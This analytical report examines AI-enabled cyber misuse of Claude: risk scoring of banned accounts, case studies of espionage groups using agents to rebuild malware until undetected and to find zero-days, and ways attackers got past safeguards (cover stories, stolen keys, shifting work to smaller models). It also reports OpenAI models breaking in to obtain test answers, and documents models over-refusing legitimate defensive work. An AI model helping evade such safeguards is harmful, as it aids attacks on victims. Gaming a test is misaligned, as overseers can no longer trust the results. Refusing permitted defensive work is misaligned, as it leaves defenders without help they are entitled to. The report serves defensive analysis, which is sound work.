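Security teams traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any one of them will fail. Guru and colleagues added them instead. In an invented example, one user openly plans a crime and gets Claude to write working malware, but nobody has found a victim. The user's account scores 28 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 0 for impact. A second user makes a clumsy attempt at fraud and scores 10 for each. Adding gives the first account 58 and the second 30, whereas multiplying would give the first account 0 and the second 1,000.

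| Account | Parts | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware author, no known victim | 28, 30, 0 | 58 | 0 |
| Clumsy fraudster | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 1,000 |

Adding the scores puts the malware author first, while there may still be time to prevent an attack. If the scores were multiplied, investigators would start with the fraudster and ignore the malware author. Addition also gives a high score to a curious novice who produces a dangerous exploit without meaning any harm.

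A score made by adding up points, however, doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Guru and colleagues describe it as a measure of how concerning a case is. A skilled penetration tester using a coding agent could collect many points without harming anyone, so the score is better suited to deciding which accounts to investigate than which to ban.

### What set the riskiest accounts apart

Most of the banned users wanted help preparing an attack. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that 560 of the 832 accounts, or 67.3%, used Claude for malware. About 84% used it to avoid a victim's defenses. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means moving between computers on a network after breaking in.

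Those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and Guru and colleagues found no better indicator of high risk among the techniques. Part of this result may be circular. They say lateral movement is among the activities with the highest risk weight in their scoring, so accounts that used it would tend to score higher by design. To check for a similar problem with technical skill, they removed it from the score and the ranking of accounts barely changed, but they published no such check for lateral movement.

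Even if the link is real, lateral movement would be a poor warning sign by itself. At least a third of the accounts, or about 279, must have been at medium risk or above, because that was the share in the less risky half of the year. No more than 54 of them used Claude for lateral movement. A detector that looked only for lateral movement would therefore miss at least four in five of the accounts Anthropic most wanted to find.

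Technical skill and range of techniques, which investigators have often used to judge attackers, predicted little here. Skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, so each accounts for less than 8% of the variation between accounts. The least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, a small difference that makes sense if Claude supplied most of the techniques.

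Cisco Talos found in its chat logs that an attacker's skill largely determined what they got out of AI. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding, because Talos judged how good the attackers' tools were, while Anthropic scored how worrying their activity was. A novice who uses bad malware on a real victim can be more worrying than an expert who has no victim. Anthropic's and Talos's skill grades have the same weakness, because both are based on records of people using AI.

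The choice of interface made no measurable difference to risk, although 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code. This is odd, because the scoring gives coding agents and programmatic access extra points for being able to automate an attack. Guru and colleagues don't explain the result. The extra points may be too few to matter, or users of the ordinary chat window may have gained as many points elsewhere.

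GTG-1002, the espionage group from 2025, used 30 techniques and got the maximum risk score of 100. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many techniques, and several low-risk ones used more. The researchers attribute the group's higher score to its software, which let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack and choose on its own what to examine next. They conclude that such software will increasingly distinguish the most dangerous attackers.

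That is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from GTG-1002. ATT&CK has entries for stealing a password and for using it on another computer, but none for an AI deciding to do one after the other. The researchers therefore couldn't use their 13,873 observations to count the accounts that worked this way, or to test whether those accounts were riskier than the rest.

### Did attackers become more dangerous?

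The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues think users were turning from preparation to live attacks. Requests for help finding user accounts inside a compromised system rose by 8.9%, and automated copying of stolen data rose by 6.2%. The category that includes malware development fell by 12%, and phishing fell by 8.6%.

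These changes are small compared with the rise in risk, and the researchers say that the most common techniques and their frequency didn't change much. But a small change in scores can move many accounts over a threshold. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), an average increase of about six points would produce the whole rise.

Such an increase could have come from attackers doing worse things or, as the researchers acknowledge, from Anthropic getting better at finding high-risk accounts. Suppose that 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers used Claude in each half of the year, and that nothing about them changed.

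| | Low-risk accounts caught | Higher-risk accounts caught | Higher-risk share of those caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 500 | 250 | 33% |
| Second half | 500 | 640 | 56% |

In this example, better detection of the higher-risk accounts produces the same rise. Going from 250 to 640 would be a big improvement, but Anthropic had begun building detectors for such activity after the extortion case in the summer of 2025. Investigators who see more of an operation can also rate its intent and impact higher, which would raise the scores of accounts they would have caught anyway.

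The shift toward work inside victims' networks may reflect better detection as well as a change in attackers' behavior, because a detector designed to find that kind of work would increase its share of the observations. Anthropic's later cases, in which many attackers used agents inside networks, make a real increase likely. But the 22.6-point rise is a poor estimate of its size, and it applies only to accounts that Anthropic caught, banned and knew enough about to include.

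### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic linked several changes to the study.

| Finding | Reported change | State in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The riskiest accounts used Claude for work inside networks | Classifiers and probes aimed at the techniques that go with high scores | Partly in place |
| GTG-1002 stood out for how it chained stages together | Signals for multi-step autonomous work and for AI decisions about where to go next | In development |
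| Users sought malware and help copying stolen data | Real-time blocking of prohibited activity on the most capable models | In use |
| ATT&CK has no entries for autonomous behavior | Talks with MITRE about adding some | Under way |

The first two changes help Anthropic find attackers even when a single request looks ordinary, but they work slowly if evidence has to build up. In one of the September cases, according to Anthropic, a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Detection that took two weeks, as in the GTG-1002 case, would have come far too late for that victim.

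Real-time blocking can act within those three hours if the classifier recognizes the request. Anthropic says verified access can lift the blocks on dual-use work on Opus and Sonnet, but not the blocks on prohibited uses. The company's help page on these blocks doesn't cover Haiku, its family of smaller models, although attackers in the September report also used Haiku. A smaller model may be good enough to sort stolen files or repair a script, so an attacker blocked on Opus could move some of the work to Haiku.

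It is hard to tell how much the study caused these changes. Anthropic says the findings "helped inform" its safeguards, but the company was already using probes to disrupt misuse in February 2026, before the study period ended. Investigators probably passed on lessons from each case during the year, which the study later brought together. If so, the study's contribution was to show which behaviors deserved the most attention.

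Anthropic's responses to individual cases have often been narrower. It set up detection for the ShinyHunters affiliates in case they returned, and added monitoring for activity related to the Chinese-speaking group GTG-10007. After the Central African radio operation, it built automated detectors based on that operation's behavior to catch similar operations. Such detectors may miss new actors who behave differently. The changes that came from the 832 accounts should generalize better, but they should also flag more legitimate security work that uses the same techniques.

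### A Russian group that rebuilt its tools automatically

The September report describes a group, GTG-20006, that did many of the things Anthropic had learned to associate with high risk. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers.

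The group used Claude to help build its tools, collect passwords, move through networks and organize hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts. It also stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built, which revealed the drone's suppliers and an unannounced product. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology agency in North Africa.

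To reach some people indirectly, the group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. It redirected guests' traffic and tried to get them to install malware. It then combined hotel records with data from the guests' devices to choose further targets, such as Ukrainian officials.

The group's most important use of AI was probably keeping its malware hidden. Agents checked whether security products had begun to detect the malware. If so, they changed and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. The human operators mostly stepped in to improve the agents' instructions.

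A simple model shows what the group gained. If defenders need *D* days to detect a new version of the malware and the attacker needs *R* days to replace it, the attacker has an undetected version for this share of the time:

*D* / (*D* + *R*)

If defenders take ten days to detect an operation and its operators take 20 days to rebuild it, the operation is active a third of the time. If AI agents cut the rebuilding to half a day, that share rises to 95%. Defenders would then have to detect each new version within six hours to bring it back to a third.

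Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden from attackers to defenders, "at least in theory". This applies to security products that recognize known files, but rebuilding a file is less likely to fool a product that looks for what malware does, such as reading a browser's stored passwords. The group also depended on a model to do the rebuilding, so closing its accounts would have interrupted the work, at least until it got new accounts or switched to another model.

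Outside evidence gives a rough idea of how long the group operated. Microsoft (2026) had seen the hotel campaign since early May and attributed it to a part of Midnight Blizzard. CyberInsider's *Microsoft links hotel Wi-Fi hacks to Russian Midnight Blizzard hackers* reports that Microsoft had observed AI-assisted operations as early as February, though the AI used then may not have been Claude. When Microsoft published its findings at the end of July, the hotel campaign had probably been running for almost three months. Anthropic hasn't said when it first noticed the group, or whether that was before Microsoft's report.

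### A team that searched for flaws around the clock

GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organizations. One of the students had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive operations at another. Anthropic classifies the activity as espionage but doesn't say that a government ordered it.

The group took students' personal data from an education technology company and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It divided work among many agents and saved target lists, stolen passwords and instructions so a new session could continue where an earlier one ended. Thirteen other agents ran on a schedule to collect public material, including US military documents, and a related system turned it into intelligence-style reports.

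The group's agents also searched for unknown flaws in security products. They examined a product's code, suggested where it might be weak, wrote an exploit and tested it on a copy in the group's lab. If the exploit failed, they revised and retested it. One of these projects produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the group confirmed several flaws in a major product for detecting intruders.

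Much of this research had no victim yet, so a score that multiplied its parts might have come to zero. The additive score was designed for such cases. But an account that examines a product in a private lab looks much like that of an honest researcher who plans to report the flaws. Anthropic had better evidence of malice in the group's other work, which included attempts to exploit the same types of product at government organizations. Anthropic would have needed to connect the two to know what the research was for.

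### Did the lessons hold?

Both groups kept working long enough to build elaborate systems and steal a lot of data, so the safeguards in place at the time didn't stop them early. This is weaker evidence about the changes announced in June, because the September report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onward, and either group may have done much of its work before the new detectors were running.

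Anthropic disclosed how long it took to detect and investigate GTG-1002, but it has published no comparable figures for GTG-20006 or GTG-10007. Without them, readers can't tell whether the new detectors caught these groups within days, which would be a success for the June changes, or missed them for months, which would be a failure.

The trends in the September report support part of the June analysis. GTG-1002's way of working had spread widely, but Anthropic found that the attacks still relied on familiar methods such as phishing, stolen passwords and unpatched systems. Anthropic had expected this from the study, because the number and type of techniques had revealed little about GTG-1002.

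A detector for long chains of autonomous action could miss serious misuse. Anthropic says that "autonomy and harm are separate axes" and that people directed every step in several of its most serious cases. The detector would also flag many ordinary programmers, who increasingly leave coding agents to work by themselves for hours.

Groups can't be sorted neatly by autonomy either. A person made each targeting decision in GTG-20006's attacks, but scheduled programs renewed the group's stolen access and copied victims' files without human involvement. In June, Anthropic called the software that attackers build around a model the "more durable differentiator" between attackers, but by September several unrelated groups were using free versions of such software. A detector may still catch people who use it, but using it no longer shows that an attacker is exceptional.

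### What "none found" means

Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, but the scope of this claim is not entirely clear. Anthropic says this while introducing its case studies, so it could mean that none of the published cyber cases involved these models, or that investigators found no such abuse on them at all.

If it refers only to the published cases, it is weak evidence. The report describes six numbered groups in its cyber section over nine months, and Fable 5 was available for about two of those months. At the same rate, about 1.3 cases would fall in a two-month period. If a quarter of them would have involved Fable without any special safeguards (another invented figure), the expected number is 0.33. The chance of finding none is then

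e^(−0.33) ≈ 72%

The broader reading would mean much more. The 832 banned accounts amount to about 139 every two months, and Anthropic banned others that it didn't study. If only 5% of that abuse would normally have taken place on Fable, investigators should have found about seven accounts. The chance of finding none by luck would be roughly one in 1,000, so something must have kept abusers off the model or hidden them from Anthropic.

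The safeguards are the obvious explanation, but how they work also affects the count. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so an attacker could start on Fable and get every useful answer from Opus. Anthropic hasn't said which model it would count that case under. If it appears under Opus, the safeguard has still denied the attacker the stronger model but may not have prevented the attack.

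Attackers may also have avoided Fable because they expected to be blocked, as Gambit suspected of the ransomware attacker who chose an older Sonnet model. Such deterrence would be a partial success for the safeguards. Others may have stayed with a cheaper model that already did what they needed. Few criminals would have had a chance to misuse Mythos, because Anthropic initially gave it only to a small number of approved partners.

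Undetected abuse is harder to rule out. Anthropic has better records for Mythos-class models than for some others. According to SecurityBrief Asia, the company announced that it would keep all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. But Anthropic exempts some organizations, and an attacker who leaves more than 30 days between the parts of an operation might also escape a search of the stored traffic, unless Anthropic had already flagged the earlier parts.

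Anthropic has conflicting incentives when it looks for misuse of its models. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the US government can restore its export controls if the company breaks its promise to disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos, so hiding a known case would be risky. But a serious case could also lead to new restrictions on the company's best models. An outside check would therefore be worth more than Anthropic's own statement.

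### The missing before-and-after test

Anthropic has not published a measurement of how much its changes improved detection. It could do this by running the old and new detectors on the same recorded sessions and comparing how many attackers each one flags, how early, and how many honest users it flags by mistake. Anthropic would have to use accounts it banned after March 2026, because detectors developed from the 832 accounts would do well on those same accounts. The test would still leave out attackers whom neither detector had helped to find, unless it included cases from outsiders such as Gambit.

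Other companies can't easily fill the gap. They don't have Anthropic's records, and the risk score depends on Anthropic's classifiers, its investigators and Claude's grading of users' skill. OpenAI or Google could score their banned accounts similarly, but a difference in the results might come from the graders, the users or the safeguards.

Martin notes that the September report also lacks overall figures on the scale of misuse. Companies may be reluctant to publish them because readers can take a higher count as a sign of a less safe product, even when it comes from better detection. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, complained that press coverage would blame Claude for the attacks without mentioning that Anthropic had found and disclosed them. He warned that companies will stop sharing this information unless someone rewards them for it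 or requires it.

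## Protections that also stop defenders

Safeguards that recognize attacks can also block the people investigating them. In July 2026, the model-hosting company Hugging Face discovered a break-in and tried to use AI to reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first submitted the logs, which were full of real attack commands and exploits, to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

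Hugging Face then did the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. This also kept the attacker's data and the credentials mentioned in it inside the company's systems. OpenAI (2026) later established that its own models, running with reduced refusals, had broken in to find the answers to a test of their hacking ability.

Hugging Face hasn't named the providers or said whether a filter or the model refused its requests. Anthropic counts log analysis and incident response as benign uses of Fable 5, so by its standards such a block would be a mistake. A classifier that scores text could easily make this mistake, because the same exploit can appear in a victim's log and an attacker's request. Hugging Face told the providers about its experience but added that it was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

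### The "safety penalty"

Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* draws a harsher lesson from the incident, which is that safeguards meant to protect the general public also block legitimate work by security teams. When a model refuses, an analyst has to do the task by hand, possibly while an intruder is still in the network. Attackers avoid this penalty by choosing a model that doesn't refuse, such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, or by removing the safety training from another one.

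Talos thinks the penalty was worth accepting when commercial models were far ahead. It argues that open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning, while new commercial models such as Fable 5 have tighter restrictions.

If Talos is right about the gap, defenders can switch to an open-weight model too, and the penalty is mainly having to keep one ready. If a large gap remains, attackers who switch are also worse off. Many of them evidently find commercial models worth some trouble, since they invented cover stories and stole API keys to use Claude. But attackers can choose a model before they start, whereas a company may not find out that its model will refuse until a break-in is under way.

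According to Talos, switching models delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face doesn't mention a delay, and says its AI agents did in hours what would usually take days. The company was unusually well prepared because running open-weight models is its business.

Talos suggests that other organizations host their own model or rent computing from a provider that adds no filters. Hosting is expensive and needs specialists, and unfiltered capacity is often scarce. A cheaper option is to keep the commercial model and automatically send refused requests to a smaller, unrestricted one. Talos also proposes that companies in the same industry share a model and set its rules together, though they would all need it at once if someone attacked the whole industry.

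### How often models refuse defenders

Talos advises security teams to measure their own refusal rates, but gives none. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 conversations from a competition in which American students defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, and the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%.

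| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off ways into a computer) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The researchers counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals, so the rate of outright refusals was lower than the reported rate. The models date from 2024, before developers added many of their current cyber filters. That may be why log analysis caused problems for Hugging Face but not in the competition, although the students' logs may also have contained fewer live exploits.

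Even a modest refusal rate can cancel much of the time a model saves. If a task takes *h* minutes by hand and *m* minutes with a model, and the model refuses a fraction *r* of tasks, the average time is

*rh* + (1 − *r*)*m*

Suppose a model does an hour's work in six minutes. With no refusals, the team works ten times as fast. At a refusal rate of 12.2%, it works about 4.8 times as fast, and at 43.8%, only twice as fast. These estimates assume that analysts do every refused task by hand, though they could often reword the request instead. Campbell and colleagues worry more about autonomous defensive agents, which may have nobody available to reword a refused request.

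The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. But a classifier given only whether a prompt contained attack terms or a claim of authorization predicted refusals poorly, scoring 0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another, which the researchers trained on numerical representations of each prompt's meaning, scored 0.827. The models seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones in meaning, as requests about defending against an attack often do.

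Prompts that said the work was authorized were refused more often than those that didn't, 21.8% compared with 11.6%. When the researchers removed such statements from refused prompts, the refusal rate for that group of tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of this drop may be chance, since a model might accept the same prompt unchanged on a second try. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, was for prompts that had both attack terms and a claim of authorization, but there were only about ten of these, judging by the published percentages.

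In the chat logs that Talos recovered, attackers usually got help by claiming permission, which seems to contradict this result. But the models were different, and the attackers could keep trying, while the study covered single exchanges. A model that refuses at first when a user claims permission, but complies if the user persists, would produce both results. It would also hinder an honest analyst who is short of time more than a criminal who can keep trying.

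### Filters on newer models

Measurements for recent models are only partial. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, most of whom don't work in security. If fewer than one session in 20 involved security, the safeguards could have stopped every such session and still triggered in fewer than 5% overall.

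Early tests suggest that Fable 5's safeguards blocked a great deal. The testing company Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, found that Fable 5 redirected his routine incident-response and forensic tasks to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to a CSO article reposted on longform.social. Lee could still get an answer from Opus 4.8, so this kind of block hinders a defender less than the ones Hugging Face encountered.

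Older models had cyber filters too. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code about new options for git hooks, which run programs automatically when a developer saves or shares code. The system blocked the question. The filter may have reacted because attackers can use git hooks to run malicious code, but ordinary programmers use them every day.

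Anthropic has since loosened its filters. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards than on Fable 5. The company also reports 60% fewer false positives, but part of the improvement comes from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities. Penetration testing and exploit writing are still passed to an Opus model. For Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic expected roughly 85% fewer interventions than on Fable 5, according to SecurityWeek.

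### Checking the user in advance

Even a more accurate filter couldn't determine whether a penetration tester has permission, so developers also verify some users and block fewer of their requests. Anthropic started its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026, when it began testing automatic cyber blocks on Opus 4.7. It has offered three levels of access since October. OpenAI has two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, which grew out of its Trusted Access for Cyber program.

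| Level | Work it is meant for | Who can apply | What the company checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organizations | Photo ID or business registration, the applicant's security work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Also professional credentials or evidence of past tests |
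| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Also authority to test such systems, in a review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, checking code and patches | Individuals, organizations and governments | Identity, trustworthiness, intended use |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research | Businesses | The same, with separate approval for the GPT-6 Cyber model |

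A testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access with a recognized accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. A smaller firm with neither must have at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, and a document or client reference from recent work. Organizations must also attest that they run background checks and control their staff's devices, so Anthropic relies partly on the applicant's word for these requirements.

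Verifying a tester still doesn't establish who owns the server being tested. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it doesn't describe checking those approvals one by one. A verified tester could attack a stranger's server, but Anthropic would know the tester's employer, which should deter people who don't want to risk their careers.

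Approved users mostly get fewer refusals, not necessarily a more capable model. OpenAI trained the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive on security tasks and didn't expect it to be much better at them than GPT-5.5.

Some uses stay forbidden at every level. Anthropic's list includes extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. An approval email that Fintable (2026) received from Anthropic also excludes ransomware development. OpenAI continued to block credential theft, malware deployment and unauthorized attacks on other people's systems when it expanded its program with GPT-5.5, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*.

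Both companies also keep monitoring verified users. Besides its data-retention rule, Anthropic normally requires that people be able to review automated safety flags. It is developing a system in which large customers store the data themselves and do any human review by default. That protects confidential work, but it could weaken oversight if the customer is misusing the model. OpenAI doesn't automatically let verified users opt out of data retention.

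### Project Glasswing

Anthropic at first gave its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to defenders. Project Glasswing, announced on April 7, 2026, let selected organizations use the unreleased model for defensive security work. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Apple, Google, Nvidia and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the partners. By early June, Anthropic had expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments.

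Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models reached everyone else, including criminals. It chose the partners itself and later worked with the US government on expanding access. It now focuses on organizations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements.

In June, Anthropic upgraded the partners to Mythos 5 and lifted the model's cyber safeguards for them. Without those safeguards, the choice of partners and the condition that they use the model for defense became important protections. Anthropic also retains data from the partners' use for 30 days, as it does for models of this class.

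Opus 5, which anyone could use from July, found vulnerabilities at about the same rate as Mythos 5, according to SecurityWeek, though it was much worse at writing exploits. The first partners therefore had only three to four months before a similar ability to find flaws became widely available. That is enough time for a company to fix many flaws in its own software, but probably not to get every customer to install the updates.

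### Small teams and independent researchers

Selective access favors organizations that can prove their credentials. A large bank can name its testing team and produce a security certificate, while a skilled independent researcher may have neither. Individuals can't apply for either company's offensive testing level. At OpenAI, they can apply only for Daybreak Blue, which leaves the standard safeguards in place on GPT-6.2 Astra, so they get fewer refusals only on some older or less capable models.

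Anthropic's Defense Access level partly addresses this objection. Individuals can apply, including bug-bounty hunters and volunteers who maintain open-source software, and the level now includes Mythos models. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two days. The target for Red Team applications is two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. Even two days is a long wait during a break-in, so a small team has to apply before it needs help.

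People can also benefit without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a specific result, such as a suggested patch. The user can't ask the model for an exploit. A patch still reveals where a flaw is, which can help someone write an exploit by other means, but doing so takes more work than asking the model for one. Anthropic also set up a fund of $35 million in Claude credits for organizations that help secure open-source software.

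### Stolen and borrowed access

A verified account is a more attractive target than an ordinary one, and criminals have already tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors. Anthropic limits API keys under Defense Access to seven days, so a key stolen at a random moment would work for another three and a half days on average. That is much shorter than the three weeks in the ShinyHunters case, but still long enough for a fast attacker to do serious damage.

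Both companies have tightened their login rules. Anthropic plans to stop allowing long-lived keys under Defense Access on December 15, 2026, and already requires customers to turn off API keys in the Console workspaces they use for the two higher levels. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI requires individual users of its most cyber-focused models to turn on extra account security. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts API requests only from approved internet addresses, so a stolen key is of little use outside the customer's network.

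Lending access is harder to prevent, because the lender can help the borrower pass these checks. Anthropic limits its higher access levels to people on the team named in the application. If an organization exceeds its user limit in the Claude Console, all its workspaces lose the special access until it returns to the limit. On Anthropic's Team plans, however, Defense Access applies to every user, including those who do no security work. OpenAI leaves reduced refusals off until an administrator enables them, and forbids customers from sharing or selling access.

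### Who decides who is a defender?

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises the broader objection that a security company's success, which used to depend largely on its staff, data and infrastructure, may now also depend on getting access to an AI company's models. Organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Axios also points out that selective access lets developers make money from powerful models while restricting the models' most dangerous abilities.

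The developers have a conflict of interest because they also sell security products. Anthropic's Claude Security, for example, scans customers' code with a Mythos model. A rival that wants to build similar products on Claude under the verification program needs Anthropic's approval for each one, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly.

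Published criteria partly limit this power. Anthropic now accepts accreditations and vulnerability credits that other organizations award, so applicants can see what they lack, and they can apply again after seven days. OpenAI says that buying its products doesn't guarantee access. But Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and it describes no appeal to anyone outside the company.

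Governments also influence who gets access, which doesn't necessarily make it fairer. When the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The first organizations to regain access to Mythos 5 were American, and Mythos 5.1 was also available only to US organizations at first. A hospital in another country may have to wait longer for the best tools than an American hospital facing the same attackers.

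### Has verified access helped?

There is little public evidence so far of how much the access improves organizations' security. The number of Glasswing partners and the long wait for Red Team Access show only that organizations want fewer restrictions. In its August post, Anthropic says the project helped scan and patch widely used open-source software, but doesn't say how many flaws the partners fixed.

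Verified users are still sometimes blocked. Anthropic warned Fintable that it might see false positives even for work its approval covered, and gave it a form for reporting them. OpenAI tells users that some safeguards can still apply under Daybreak Red. Neither company appears to have published how often it blocks verified users compared with everyone else, or how many verified accounts it has banned for misuse.

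The break-in at Hugging Face might have been a useful test of OpenAI's trusted access program, but OpenAI added the company only afterward. Incident response and malware analysis are among the main uses of Daybreak Blue, so earlier approval might have let Hugging Face submit its logs to an OpenAI model. The company would still have had to send the credentials in those logs to an outside provider, which it avoided by running GLM-5.2 itself.
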